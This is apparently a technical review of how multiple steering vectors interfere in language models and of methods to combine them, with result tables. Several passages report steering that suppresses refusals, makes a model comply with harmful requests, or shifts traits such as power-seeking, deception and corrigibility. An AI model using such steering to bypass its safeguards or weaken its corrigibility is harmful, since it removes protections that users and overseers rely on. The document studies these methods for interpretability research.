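Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how quickly text degrades with a single vector. They steered summaries of conversations, news stories and scientific papers, using 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. As a check on their automatic measures, they had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each steering strength. These are its ratings for what appears to be readability steering:

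| Coefficient | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Text quality barely changed up to a steering coefficient of 1, then fell quickly. If the damage depended only on the total length of the shift, four perpendicular vectors of equal length at a coefficient of 1 would damage the text as much as one vector at 2. This is a prediction, because the experiments didn't combine vectors. As steering got stronger, the model first invented details that suited the target, such as happy events under positive-sentiment steering, and then repeated words associated with it. Larger models were more robust.

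The damage also depends on the vector's direction, so length can't be the whole explanation. On Llama 8B, the toxicity vector degraded summaries substantially at coefficients above 1, while the sentiment vector caused milder damage that started at higher coefficients. Differences in vector length could account for some of this. Braun's thesis on unreliable steering vectors proposes that stronger steering both moves activations away from their usual region and changes more unrelated features. The changes to unrelated features would depend heavily on the vector's direction.

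In the five-vector experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, the model increasingly gave the same answer to every question (mode collapse) as the shared coefficient approached 2 or −2. At a coefficient of 2, five perpendicular vectors of equal length would produce a total shift of 2√5, or about 4.5 times the length of one vector. But at layer 15, the sycophancy vector alone passed their check for mode collapse at −5, which would be a longer shift if the vectors were equally long. Their real lengths differed, so total length could still be the cause, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that B is the same for every direction.

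### Later layers don't simply add the effects

Two vectors can interact in the layers after the injection even if the text stays fluent, partly because of normalisation. A Llama model rescales a copy of the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP block, so a vector's effect on that block depends on its share of the total activation.

Suppose an activation has length 10, each steering vector has length 5, and all of them are perpendicular to each other. The table shows the length of each component after the model rescales their sum to length 1.

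| Number of vectors | Each steering vector | Original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Each new vector weakens the others, even when they don't overlap at all. It also weakens the original activation, which carries the information about the prompt. Raising the coefficients to compensate would shrink the original activation's share even further.

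Individual neurons can also respond differently to a combination of vectors than to either vector alone. For example, a neuron might activate only when its input exceeds zero, and its input might start at −1. If two vectors each add 0.7, either one alone raises the input to −0.3, which leaves the neuron inactive. Together they raise it to 0.4, which activates the neuron. Two vectors that seem harmless separately may therefore cause a side effect when combined.

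Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar interaction when they removed directions instead of adding them. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond mainly to one language. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing two French features together harmed the model's prediction of French text more than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. For Spanish and Japanese text, the combined harm was about equal to the sum. A likely explanation is that each French feature can partly replace the other, so the model's predictions worsen most when both are gone. If so, adding two such features might produce less than the sum of their separate effects, because the first would already produce most of the effect.

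Vectors injected at separate layers can also interact because an early vector changes the activations to which a later one is added. Van der Weij and colleagues saw little sign of this, but their first and last vectors were only four layers apart, which made the test fairly easy. Kang and colleagues left 20 layers between the language vector and the refusal-suppression vector on Llama 70B, and the combination still had its largest and steadiest lead over prompting on that model. So an early vector doesn't necessarily disrupt a later one, even when many layers process its effect first.

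### Does the angle predict how well vectors combine?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that the cosine similarity of two vectors may be a good predictor of whether they combine well. Their language vectors are almost perpendicular to the refusal-suppression vector and slightly less so to the conciseness vector. This fits the results of the two combinations, but the difference in prompt quality could also explain them.

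The most specific support comes from Qwen2.5 32B. German and Russian were the only languages whose overall scores fell with refusal suppression, and their vectors overlap most with the refusal-suppression vector in late layers. If overlap were irrelevant, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of the two declines matching the two highest of the nine cosines. But the researchers chose this example from several models and combinations, so those odds overstate the evidence. They call the support preliminary and the relationship imperfect.

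Their data are also a weak test of the conjecture, because the cosines between different kinds of vector are all close to zero. The overlap for conciseness is larger in languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length rather than a shared behaviour.

Ogasawara and colleagues cover a much wider range of angles between vectors. They steered one trait at a time while varying a second vector's coefficient from −2 to 2, and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score. A higher standard deviation means the second vector interferes more. The results for wealth-seeking are the most informative because the second vectors range from strongly overlapping to nearly perpendicular.

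| Second vector | Cosine with the wealth vector | Variation in the wealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.776 |
| AI coordination | 0.62 | 0.757 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.586 |
| Myopia | 0.028 | 0.571 |

Interference falls only a little as the vectors become more perpendicular. The myopia vector causes 74% as much variation as the power-seeking vector, but would cause only about 4% as much if overlap were the only cause and the vectors had equal lengths. The angle mattered more for corrigibility, where the variation fell from 2.221 at a cosine of 0.81 to 1.290 at a cosine of 0.30.

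Coefficients of −2 and 2 are twice the limits of the steerable range, so general disruption at these extreme settings may cause some of the remaining variation. It can't explain all of it, because the wealth and myopia vectors interact even within the normal range, although they are almost perpendicular. The wealth vector moved the wealth score by 1.93 when the myopia vector was set to −1, and by 1.20 when the myopia vector was set to +1.

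### Side effects that the angle doesn't explain

Two steering vectors often have unequal effects on each other's target behavior, even though the cosine between them is the same in both directions. On Qwen 32B, Braun and colleagues found that steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. They suggest this is because toxic text is usually negative, while negative text need not be toxic.

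A floor effect may also explain why the sentiment vector did not raise toxicity. Even the toxicity vector left toxicity in the summaries near zero except at high strengths, so the sentiment vector's failure to raise it is weak evidence about whether the two directions overlap. Apart from the effect of toxicity on sentiment, the researchers found no meaningful side effects among topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability until the text degraded. They tested one vector at a time and left combinations to future work.

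*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports less encouraging results for a smaller model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M. Steering a sparse autoencoder feature changed its own concept as expected, but also had significant effects, measured with a probe, on supposedly unrelated concepts. Raising the correlation between concepts in the training data, up to 0.9, left the pattern much the same, so correlated data don't seem to be the main source of these side effects.

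Another proposed cause is a shortage of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates it with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They can't all be perpendicular, so steering one must affect at least one other. A language model probably represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the same must happen on a larger scale.

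Chance overlap is too small to explain how much two or five vectors interfere. Random directions in Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and four random unit vectors would together move the activation only about 0.03 along the direction of a fifth. A cosine of 0.87 must have another source, such as a real connection between the behaviours or similar wording in the examples used to build the vectors.

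The linear representation hypothesis, which the cylindrical hypothesis is meant to improve on, treats independent concepts as perpendicular only under a special inner product, which can stretch some directions relative to others. Two vectors could therefore be independent by this definition and still have an ordinary cosine similarity well above zero, or have one near zero without being independent.

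### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with the same effect

The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that the angle between steering vectors doesn't guarantee that their effects are separate. The experiments used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. They started with a vector that, when added at layer 8, makes the model answer in Python code even if the question has nothing to do with programming.

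An optimiser then searched for a new vector that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16 but was perpendicular to the original and to every vector found before it. Repeating the search gave 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python. Later ones mostly made it refuse or comply with a harmful request.

Steering vectors that are perpendicular at the injection layer can still have the same effect on later layers. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, both vectors have the same effect.

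But averaging the real vectors mostly failed, although this simple example also predicts that the average of the two, (1, 0), would work equally well. On a harmful request, the average of the first two produced code, a refusal or a mixture of both. The average of three made the model comply in ordinary prose, and with the average of 20 it refused as usual.

Part of the reason is that averaging the vectors weakens them. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7 no longer produced code. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 is even shorter, at 20/√20, or about 4.5.

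Still, length alone doesn't explain the failure if all the vectors work by pushing along one shared coding direction, because averaging would preserve that push and shrink only the rest. More likely, the layers between 8 and 16 respond nonlinearly, so that each vector reaches a similar result by a somewhat different route. Mixing small amounts of many vectors then doesn't activate any route strongly enough.

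These steering vectors are unusual because the optimiser selected them for having the same effect and put no limit on their length. They may therefore work by causing activations that the model rarely produces. Jacob G-W considers this possibility but notes that the vectors also work on other prompts. There were far fewer close matches for two other behaviours, answering as an alien species and posing science problems. Perpendicular vectors therefore don't always have independent effects, but a small cosine may still be a useful sign of independence for ordinary vectors built from different behaviours.

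### Results as the number of vectors grows

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how the effect of steering changes with the number of traits. It compares several ways of combining vectors on PLUME, a set of writing tasks built around user preferences. With every method, the traits become weaker as more are added. With four traits, most methods have no effect or a negative one.

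Methods that scale vectors to length one kept the text much more coherent than the other methods, which made it incoherent. With the scaled vectors, coherence even rose as traits were added, so the paper suggests increasing the coefficient with the number of traits.

That advice has a drawback, which is easiest to see if the scaled methods average their vectors. Averaging four perpendicular vectors of length one reduces each to a strength of 0.25 and gives a total length of 0.5, which would explain why the text becomes more coherent while the traits fade. Multiplying the average by four restores each vector to full strength but raises the total length to 2, twice that of a single vector, so no coefficient can keep each vector at full strength and the total length at one.

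*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests steering with up to ten attributes at once. Its method learns a set of shared directions for the attributes, so the results don't show what would happen if the vectors were simply added. Interference was modest with up to eight attributes, but with nine or ten, some attributes scored the same as or worse than they did without steering. Strong attributes such as refusal and style dominated the shared directions, and weaker attributes lost most of their gains.

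Researchers have measured how results change with the number of vectors, but neither curve distinguishes between the possible causes. The effect of each vector may fall because it has a smaller share of the total, because the vectors overlap, or because later layers respond differently to the combination. The number at which adding more stops helping also depends on the method and the traits, so neither four nor nine is a general limit.

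### More layers can also make one vector worse

Adding the same kind of vector at several layers can fail too. Deng and colleagues steered a model to identify text in one language as another. They built a separate vector for each layer and added these vectors at one, two or three consecutive layers. As they used more layers, plain steering worked less well and did more damage to the model's predictions of text in other languages. They attribute this to repeated changes that push the activations away from their normal distribution.

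However, this comparison changes the amount of steering as well as the number of layers. Language vectors from neighbouring layers probably point in similar directions, because the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next. Adding three similar vectors at full strength would produce nearly three times the shift of one, compared with 1.7 times for three perpendicular vectors. A fairer test would keep the total shift constant by reducing the coefficient at each layer.

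Deng and colleagues also tried adding the vectors only at tokens where features of the original language were active. This version improved with more layers, and it usually damaged other languages less at three layers than plain steering did at one. The problem is therefore more likely to be too much steering, including at tokens that don't need it, than the number of layers itself.

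## Which ways of combining vectors reduce interference?

Interference falls most clearly when a method adjusts the steering to each activation, either by moving the activation to a chosen position or by leaving it alone if it already shows the behaviour. Making the vectors perpendicular helps less. Researchers have tested these methods on combinations of two to five behaviours, nearly always in open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Plain addition worked as well as one of the newer methods when researchers searched for the best strength at which to add the vectors.

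### Steering in the vectors' own coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains. For two vectors u and v of length one,

h = r + pu + qv

where r is the part of the activation perpendicular to both. Solving a small system of equations gives p and q. The researchers change these two numbers, leave r alone and put the activation back together. They call this orthogonalisation, because p and q act as separate axes even when u and v overlap.

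The new coordinates don't remove the overlap by themselves. Adding d to p gives

h′ = r + (p + d)u + qv = h + du

which is plain steering with u. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8, and the activation h = (1.4, 0.3), so that p = 1 and q = 0.5. Adding 1 to p leaves q at 0.5, but it raises the activation's position along v, v·h, from 1.3 to 2.1. Later layers receive exactly the same activation as they would with plain steering.

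Any benefit must therefore come from how the researchers choose p and q. In their main version, they set both to targets, as they do with single vectors. A target of +1 is the average coordinate of examples that show the behaviour, and −1 is the average for examples of its opposite, with adjustments for each vector's steerable range.

Setting both targets in one step also prevents the second adjustment from undoing the first. Suppose u and v have a cosine of 0.87 and an experimenter sets the position along u first. If setting the position along v then takes a shift of 2, that shift also moves the activation by 1.74 along u.

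### The warmth that comes back

The paper's main demonstration is the psychotherapy example, in which plain addition of both vectors cut warmth by half.

| Trait scored | No steering | Sycophancy subtracted only | Both, plain addition | Both, additive version of the new method | Both, set to targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

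The new versions recover 12 or 13 of the 31.5 points of warmth that plain addition loses, while reducing sycophancy by the same amount. Warmth stays far below its unsteered level because most of the original loss was a side effect of the sycophancy vector, and changing coordinates doesn't alter its effect.

The additive version, which the paper lists as one way to change the coordinates, scores 12 points higher on warmth than plain addition. By the algebra above, the two should give the same result with the same coefficients. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their coefficients or steerable ranges, but the paper doesn't identify the difference. A stronger warmth push would fit the figures, because the warmth vector alone barely affects sycophancy.

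Setting targets adds only one more point. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests the test had 200 questions, so the one-point gain may represent two answers.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training activations, they found almost none in the region for answers that are warm but not sycophantic, so setting an activation to a target there puts the model in a state it rarely produces.

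### Targets do most of the work

The paper's larger tests separate the effect of setting targets from the effect of changing coordinates. The table shows how much, on Llama 2 7B Chat, one trait's score varied as the researchers changed the strength of a second trait. Lower values mean less interference.

| Method | Ten strongly overlapping pairs, average | Wealth-seeking, with myopia as the second trait |
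|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.508 | 0.571 |
| Targets one at a time, scored trait set first | 0.975 | 0.227 |
| Targets one at a time, scored trait set last | 0.355 | 0.211 |
| Targets set jointly in new coordinates | 0.827 | 0.223 |

The wealth and myopia vectors have almost no overlap to correct, but setting targets still reduces the variation by about 60%, with or without a change of coordinates. For the overlapping pairs, the joint method reduces the variation by 45%.

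The joint method also does much worse than setting the scored trait last. One possible reason is that fixing p doesn't fix the activation's position along u, which is p + cq for vectors with cosine c. If later layers respond to that position, the first trait still depends on the setting for the second. This explanation fits the six pairs drawn from power-seeking, AI coordination and corrigibility, where the average variation is 1.09 with the joint method and 0.32 when the scored trait comes last. It doesn't fit the four overlapping pairs that include wealth-seeking, where the two figures are almost equal.

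An experimenter could instead solve for the positions u·h and v·h together. The order would again not matter, but setting two overlapping traits in opposite directions would require the long shifts calculated earlier.

Ogasawara and colleagues also measured the range of scores each method could produce while the second trait stayed fixed. For overlapping pairs, plain addition had an average range of 1.55 with the second trait at −1 and 1.79 with it at +1. The joint method had ranges of 3.22 and 3.51. Setting targets without the new coordinates gave 3.22 and 3.04, so the coordinates widened the range only when the second trait was at +1. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards unbiased, non-toxic and truthful answers, the new coordinates lowered the scores by 1 to 5.5 points compared with setting targets alone.

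The joint method had a smaller advantage on written answers than on two-option questions. When GPT-5 mini rated the written answers from 0 to 10, the joint method's range was 15% to 18% larger than plain addition's, compared with double on two-option questions. Setting targets without the new coordinates gave ranges of only 0.09 and 0.16, which means almost no control. If this result holds, it is the best evidence for the coordinates, but it contradicts the two-option results so sharply that the test may be faulty.

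On Qwen3 8B, plain addition did slightly better than the joint method, with an average range of 0.58 versus 0.54 over both settings. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that their method mostly generalises to Qwen, which seems too generous.

### Learning when to push

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scales a steering vector separately for each token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn one gate and one vector for each behaviour. Their method, MAT-Steer, computes

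h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + Gₖ(h)vₖ, where Gᵢ(h) = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

If wᵢ·h + bᵢ is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the vector acts at nearly full strength. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the vector has almost no effect. The method then rescales h′ to the original length of h.

The language model stays frozen while training adjusts the vectors and gates to satisfy four aims:

- Steered activations from bad answers should resemble activations from good ones in their whole distribution, as well as their average.
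- Gates should stay near zero on activations from good answers.
- Few gates should open on any one activation from a bad answer.
- The vectors should be nearly perpendicular to each other.

Achieving the last aim means changing the vectors themselves, which Ogasawara and colleagues' coordinates don't do. This change has a drawback if two behaviours share a direction, because perpendicular vectors can't both point fully along it.

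On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ, from 48.1% to 57.6% on ToxiGen and from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, according to figures that Ogasawara and colleagues quote. Their own unsteered model scored 89% on ToxiGen, and they could not explain why this was so far above the quoted 48.1%. A likely reason is that they used the chat version, while Nguyen and colleagues give their main results for "Llama-3.1-8B", which they list separately from the chat version. Post-training may therefore already provide much of the improvement that MAT-Steer achieved on toxicity.

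Nguyen and colleagues also tested written answers on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 gave MAT-Steer's answer the higher average score in 56% of comparisons with the best rival steering method and in 63% of comparisons with DPO. The average seems to include verbosity, so an answer could win just for being longer.

*ORBIT* reran MAT-Steer and reported much less favourable results. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, MAT-Steer lowered helpfulness from 3.47 to 3.23 out of 4 and made answers longer, although the goal was to shorten them. On personality traits, it scored below plain addition. *ORBIT* presents a competing method, so MAT-Steer might have been tuned less well there than in its own paper.

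Scalena and colleagues' dynamic activation composition sets the steering strength token by token and gave the best balance in their experiments. For each token, it compares the model's predictions with and without strong steering and uses their KL divergence as the coefficient, up to a fixed maximum, so it needs no trained gate. Suppose the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 0.9 and an Italian word 0.1, and strong steering reverses them. The divergence is about 1.76, so the method steers strongly. After several Italian words, both predictions favour Italian, so the divergence is close to zero and steering nearly stops. This reduces the combined strength of several vectors without changing the angles between them.

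### Following a classifier's gradient

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace the vectors with a small neural network. They train it to recognise behaviours from activations, then use it to find the change that would make the wanted behaviours look more likely. Their method, K-Steering, computes

h′ = h − a∇L(h)

where L is the average raw score for unwanted behaviours minus the average for wanted ones.

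The connection with plain addition is easiest to see if the classifier is linear. If its score for behaviour i is wᵢ·h and the user wants behaviours 1 and 2, then

h′ = h + a(w₁ + w₂)/2

which is a merged injection of two averaged vectors. K-Steering differs only because its classifier is nonlinear, so the direction of the push depends on the activation. It can use one direction for an activation that lacks both behaviours and another for one that lacks only the second.

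Oozeer and colleagues tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles on three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used a separate classifier at the last layer to measure how much the average probability of the wanted labels rose. The table shows the results for tones, averaged over the three models.

| Tones combined | Largest possible rise | Plain addition | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
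| 1 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Much of the fall in these figures comes from the measure rather than from interference. The six probabilities sum to 1, so the average for three tones can't exceed 0.33, and the unsteered average over all combinations is 0.17. K-Steering achieves 40%, 47% and 46% of the possible rise from the unsteered average to the maximum, with no sign of weakening. Plain addition achieves 19%, 37% and 14%.

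This measure may favour K-Steering, because one classifier guides the steering and another of the same design scores it. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the 15 combinations with the largest gaps between the two methods. Their classifier had favoured K-Steering in all 15, while the judge favoured it in ten, but in only two of the five combinations with three labels.

K-Steering left accuracy on a 171-question sample of MMLU exactly unchanged, whether it applied one, two or three tones. Plain addition lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. K-Steering's unchanged score could mean that it protects the model's knowledge, or that it hardly affected answers in this format.

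### Filters instead of vectors

Conceptors replace the vector with a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation and shrinks others. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, build one for each behaviour from example activations. If R is the matrix of average products between pairs of activation entries, the conceptor is

C = R(R + s⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and s sets how selective the filter is. With s = 1, a direction in which the examples have an average squared size of 9 keeps 90% of its length, and one with a squared size of 0.11 keeps 10%. Steering multiplies the activation by C and a constant.

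Two conceptors combine through an operation called AND:

C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If two filters each keep 90% of a direction, combining them with AND keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, AND keeps about 10%, while OR would keep about 90%. AND therefore preserves the directions that matter to both behaviours, and OR preserves those that matter to either. The combined filter never keeps more than 100% of a direction before the constant is applied, so two overlapping behaviours don't double the steering along a direction they share.

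Postmus and Abreu report that these combinations outperformed adding steering vectors on their tasks. However, a conceptor can only amplify or shrink what an activation already contains, so it can't supply a direction that is absent. It also needs far more storage than a steering vector. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, a conceptor has 4,096² entries, or about 17 million, while a steering vector has 4,096.

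### Rotating instead of adding

*ORBIT* keeps the length of the activation constant and changes only its direction. For each behaviour, the method takes the difference in means plus a second axis, along which the paired examples vary most apart from that difference. All these axes together span a small subspace. At each token, the method then takes four steps:

1. Measure the activation's position along each behaviour's main direction.
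2. Give each behaviour a weight equal to how far the position lies on the wrong side of zero, or zero if it lies on the right side.
3. Add the main directions in proportion to these weights to get one target direction.
4. Rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along the target, and leave the rest alone.

For example, suppose an activation has components of −3 and −4 along two perpendicular behaviour directions and no other component in the subspace. The part to rotate has length 5, and the target direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the rotation changes the components to +3 and +4.

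If the activation starts at −3 for the first behaviour and +4 for the second, only the first has a weight. The published pseudocode, followed literally, moves these positions to +5 and 0, which removes the second behaviour even though the activation already had it. The paper's overview also mentions rotating only within the active behaviour's plane, which would preserve the +4.

The method applies the rotation at every layer, to the normalised copy of the activation that each attention and MLP block takes as input. Repeated rotations can't lengthen an activation the way repeated additions can.

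The next table gives ratings out of 10, averaged over three chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The traits are deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy.

| Behaviours combined | No steering | Plain addition | K-Steering | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 4.28 | 6.43 |
| 2 tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| 3 tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.03 | 5.68 |
| 1 trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 1.72 | 3.46 |
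| 2 traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| 3 traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 3.59 |

The averages are only comparable within a row. Every behaviour appears equally often at each combination size, so the unsteered averages should be about the same across sizes, but they rise as more behaviours are combined. The judge probably rates an answer differently when it assesses several behaviours at once.

For traits, rotation's gain over no steering falls from 2.09 with one trait to 1.73 with three, while plain addition's gain falls from 1.22 to 0.27. For tones, the two methods are almost equal with three tones combined. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B that combined all five tones, rotation scored 4.90 and plain addition scored 4.58. Rotation's coherence was lower, at 81.6 out of 100 compared with 87.2.

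### Most of the gain comes from a gated addition

The version of *ORBIT* in that table also adds a "boost" after the rotation. The boost is the sum of the difference-in-means vectors, each multiplied by its weight from step 2 and by one overall strength. The paper describes it as the difference in means projected onto the behaviour's plane. The difference in means is already one of that plane's two axes, so the projection changes nothing and the boost is ordinary activation addition with a gate.

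It accounts for most of the effect on Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over all pairs of traits:

| Setting | Rating | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| Rotation, no boost | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| Rotation, half boost | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| Rotation, full boost | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| Rotation, double boost | 4.12 | 56.6 |

Rotation alone adds 0.30 points, and the full boost adds another 1.08. There is no run of the gated boost without rotation, so it is unclear whether rotation helps once the gate is in place.

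The paper attributes *ORBIT*'s advantage to the shared subspace. It compares *ORBIT* with simpler ways of merging separate rotations, such as adding their effects or applying them in turn. For empathy and sycophancy, only *ORBIT* clearly raised both. For concise and expert answers, *ORBIT* averaged 7.03 and the best simple method averaged 6.91. All these ratings are consistent with multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each method was tested on only 16 answers. The boost could also explain the difference if the *ORBIT* runs included it.

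### What the methods need

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each token | Most behaviours combined | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in new coordinates | Paired examples | A few projections at one layer | 3 | No general test reported |
| MAT-Steer | Labelled examples, training by gradients | Gates at one layer | 3 to 5 | No loss, according to its developers |
| K-Steering | Labelled examples, a trained classifier | A gradient through the classifier | 5 | No change on 171 MMLU questions |
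| Rotation with boost | Paired examples | Projections at every layer | 5 | Mostly within 3 points on six short tests |
| Dynamic activation composition | Paired examples | Extra passes through the whole model | 2 | Little loss of fluency |

Gradients make K-Steering harder to build into ordinary software for running models, but they don't make it slow. With the formulas and settings in *ORBIT*, steering three behaviours on an 8-billion-parameter Llama takes roughly 0.5 million multiplications per token for K-Steering, 2.4 million for rotation, which is applied at 64 places, and about 12,000 for plain addition. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measured times, and all are tiny next to the model's own 8 billion or so multiplications per token. Dynamic activation composition adds the most computation, because each additional pass takes as much as running the model again.

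Training requirements matter more than speed if the combination changes often. MAT-Steer and K-Steering need new training when a behaviour is added, while difference-in-means methods need only one new vector and some quick linear algebra.

### Is careful plain addition enough?

The newer methods still use much plain addition. An additive change in Ogasawara and colleagues' coordinates is plain addition, a linear version of K-Steering averages vectors, and *ORBIT* gets most of its measured gain on Qwen from adding ordinary vectors through a gate. Comparisons between these methods and plain addition therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned plain addition.

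Plain addition was often poorly tuned. For their main comparisons, both *ORBIT* and Oozeer and colleagues gave it the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. Behaviours often peak at a lower strength, so this rule can set the coefficient too high. *ORBIT* also applied plain addition at one layer but its own method at every layer. In its layer test on Llama 3.1 8B, plain addition at layer 16 scored 6.1 with largely meaningless text, while rotation scored 2.0 with coherent text. A smaller coefficient at layer 16 might have beaten both, but the test kept the coefficient fixed.

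In one fairer comparison, Oozeer and colleagues applied plain addition and K-Steering at every layer, tried a wide range of strengths and kept each method's best result for each of six pairs of debating styles. Their score combined steering success with coherence. Plain addition averaged 0.78 and K-Steering 0.75. Each method scored higher on two pairs, and they tied on the other two. Kang and colleagues' results on larger models are consistent with this, although their vectors were nearly perpendicular, which made the task easier.

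One argument for setting targets is that a fixed push can't suit every activation at once, however well it is tuned. Setting targets reduced interference between the wealth and myopia vectors by 60%, which supports this argument because the vectors overlapped too little to explain the interference.

The number of tuning runs also grows quickly with the number of vectors. Trying five strengths for each vector takes 25 runs for two vectors and 3,125 for five, even without varying the layers. Some behaviours stay weak even after tuning. On the pairs of traits where the gated boost raised Qwen's rating from 2.13 to 3.51, plain addition scored no higher than 2.16 at any strength *ORBIT* reports, although the difference in layers makes that comparison unfair too.

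Plain addition with separately tuned strengths is the sensible place to start when two properties' vectors barely overlap, as with a language and a format. Setting targets or adding a gate is more worthwhile for broad dispositions, especially when some activations already show the behaviour. Neither is guaranteed to separate two closely related traits. In the sycophancy and warmth test, even the best method left warmth 18.5 points below its unsteered level.
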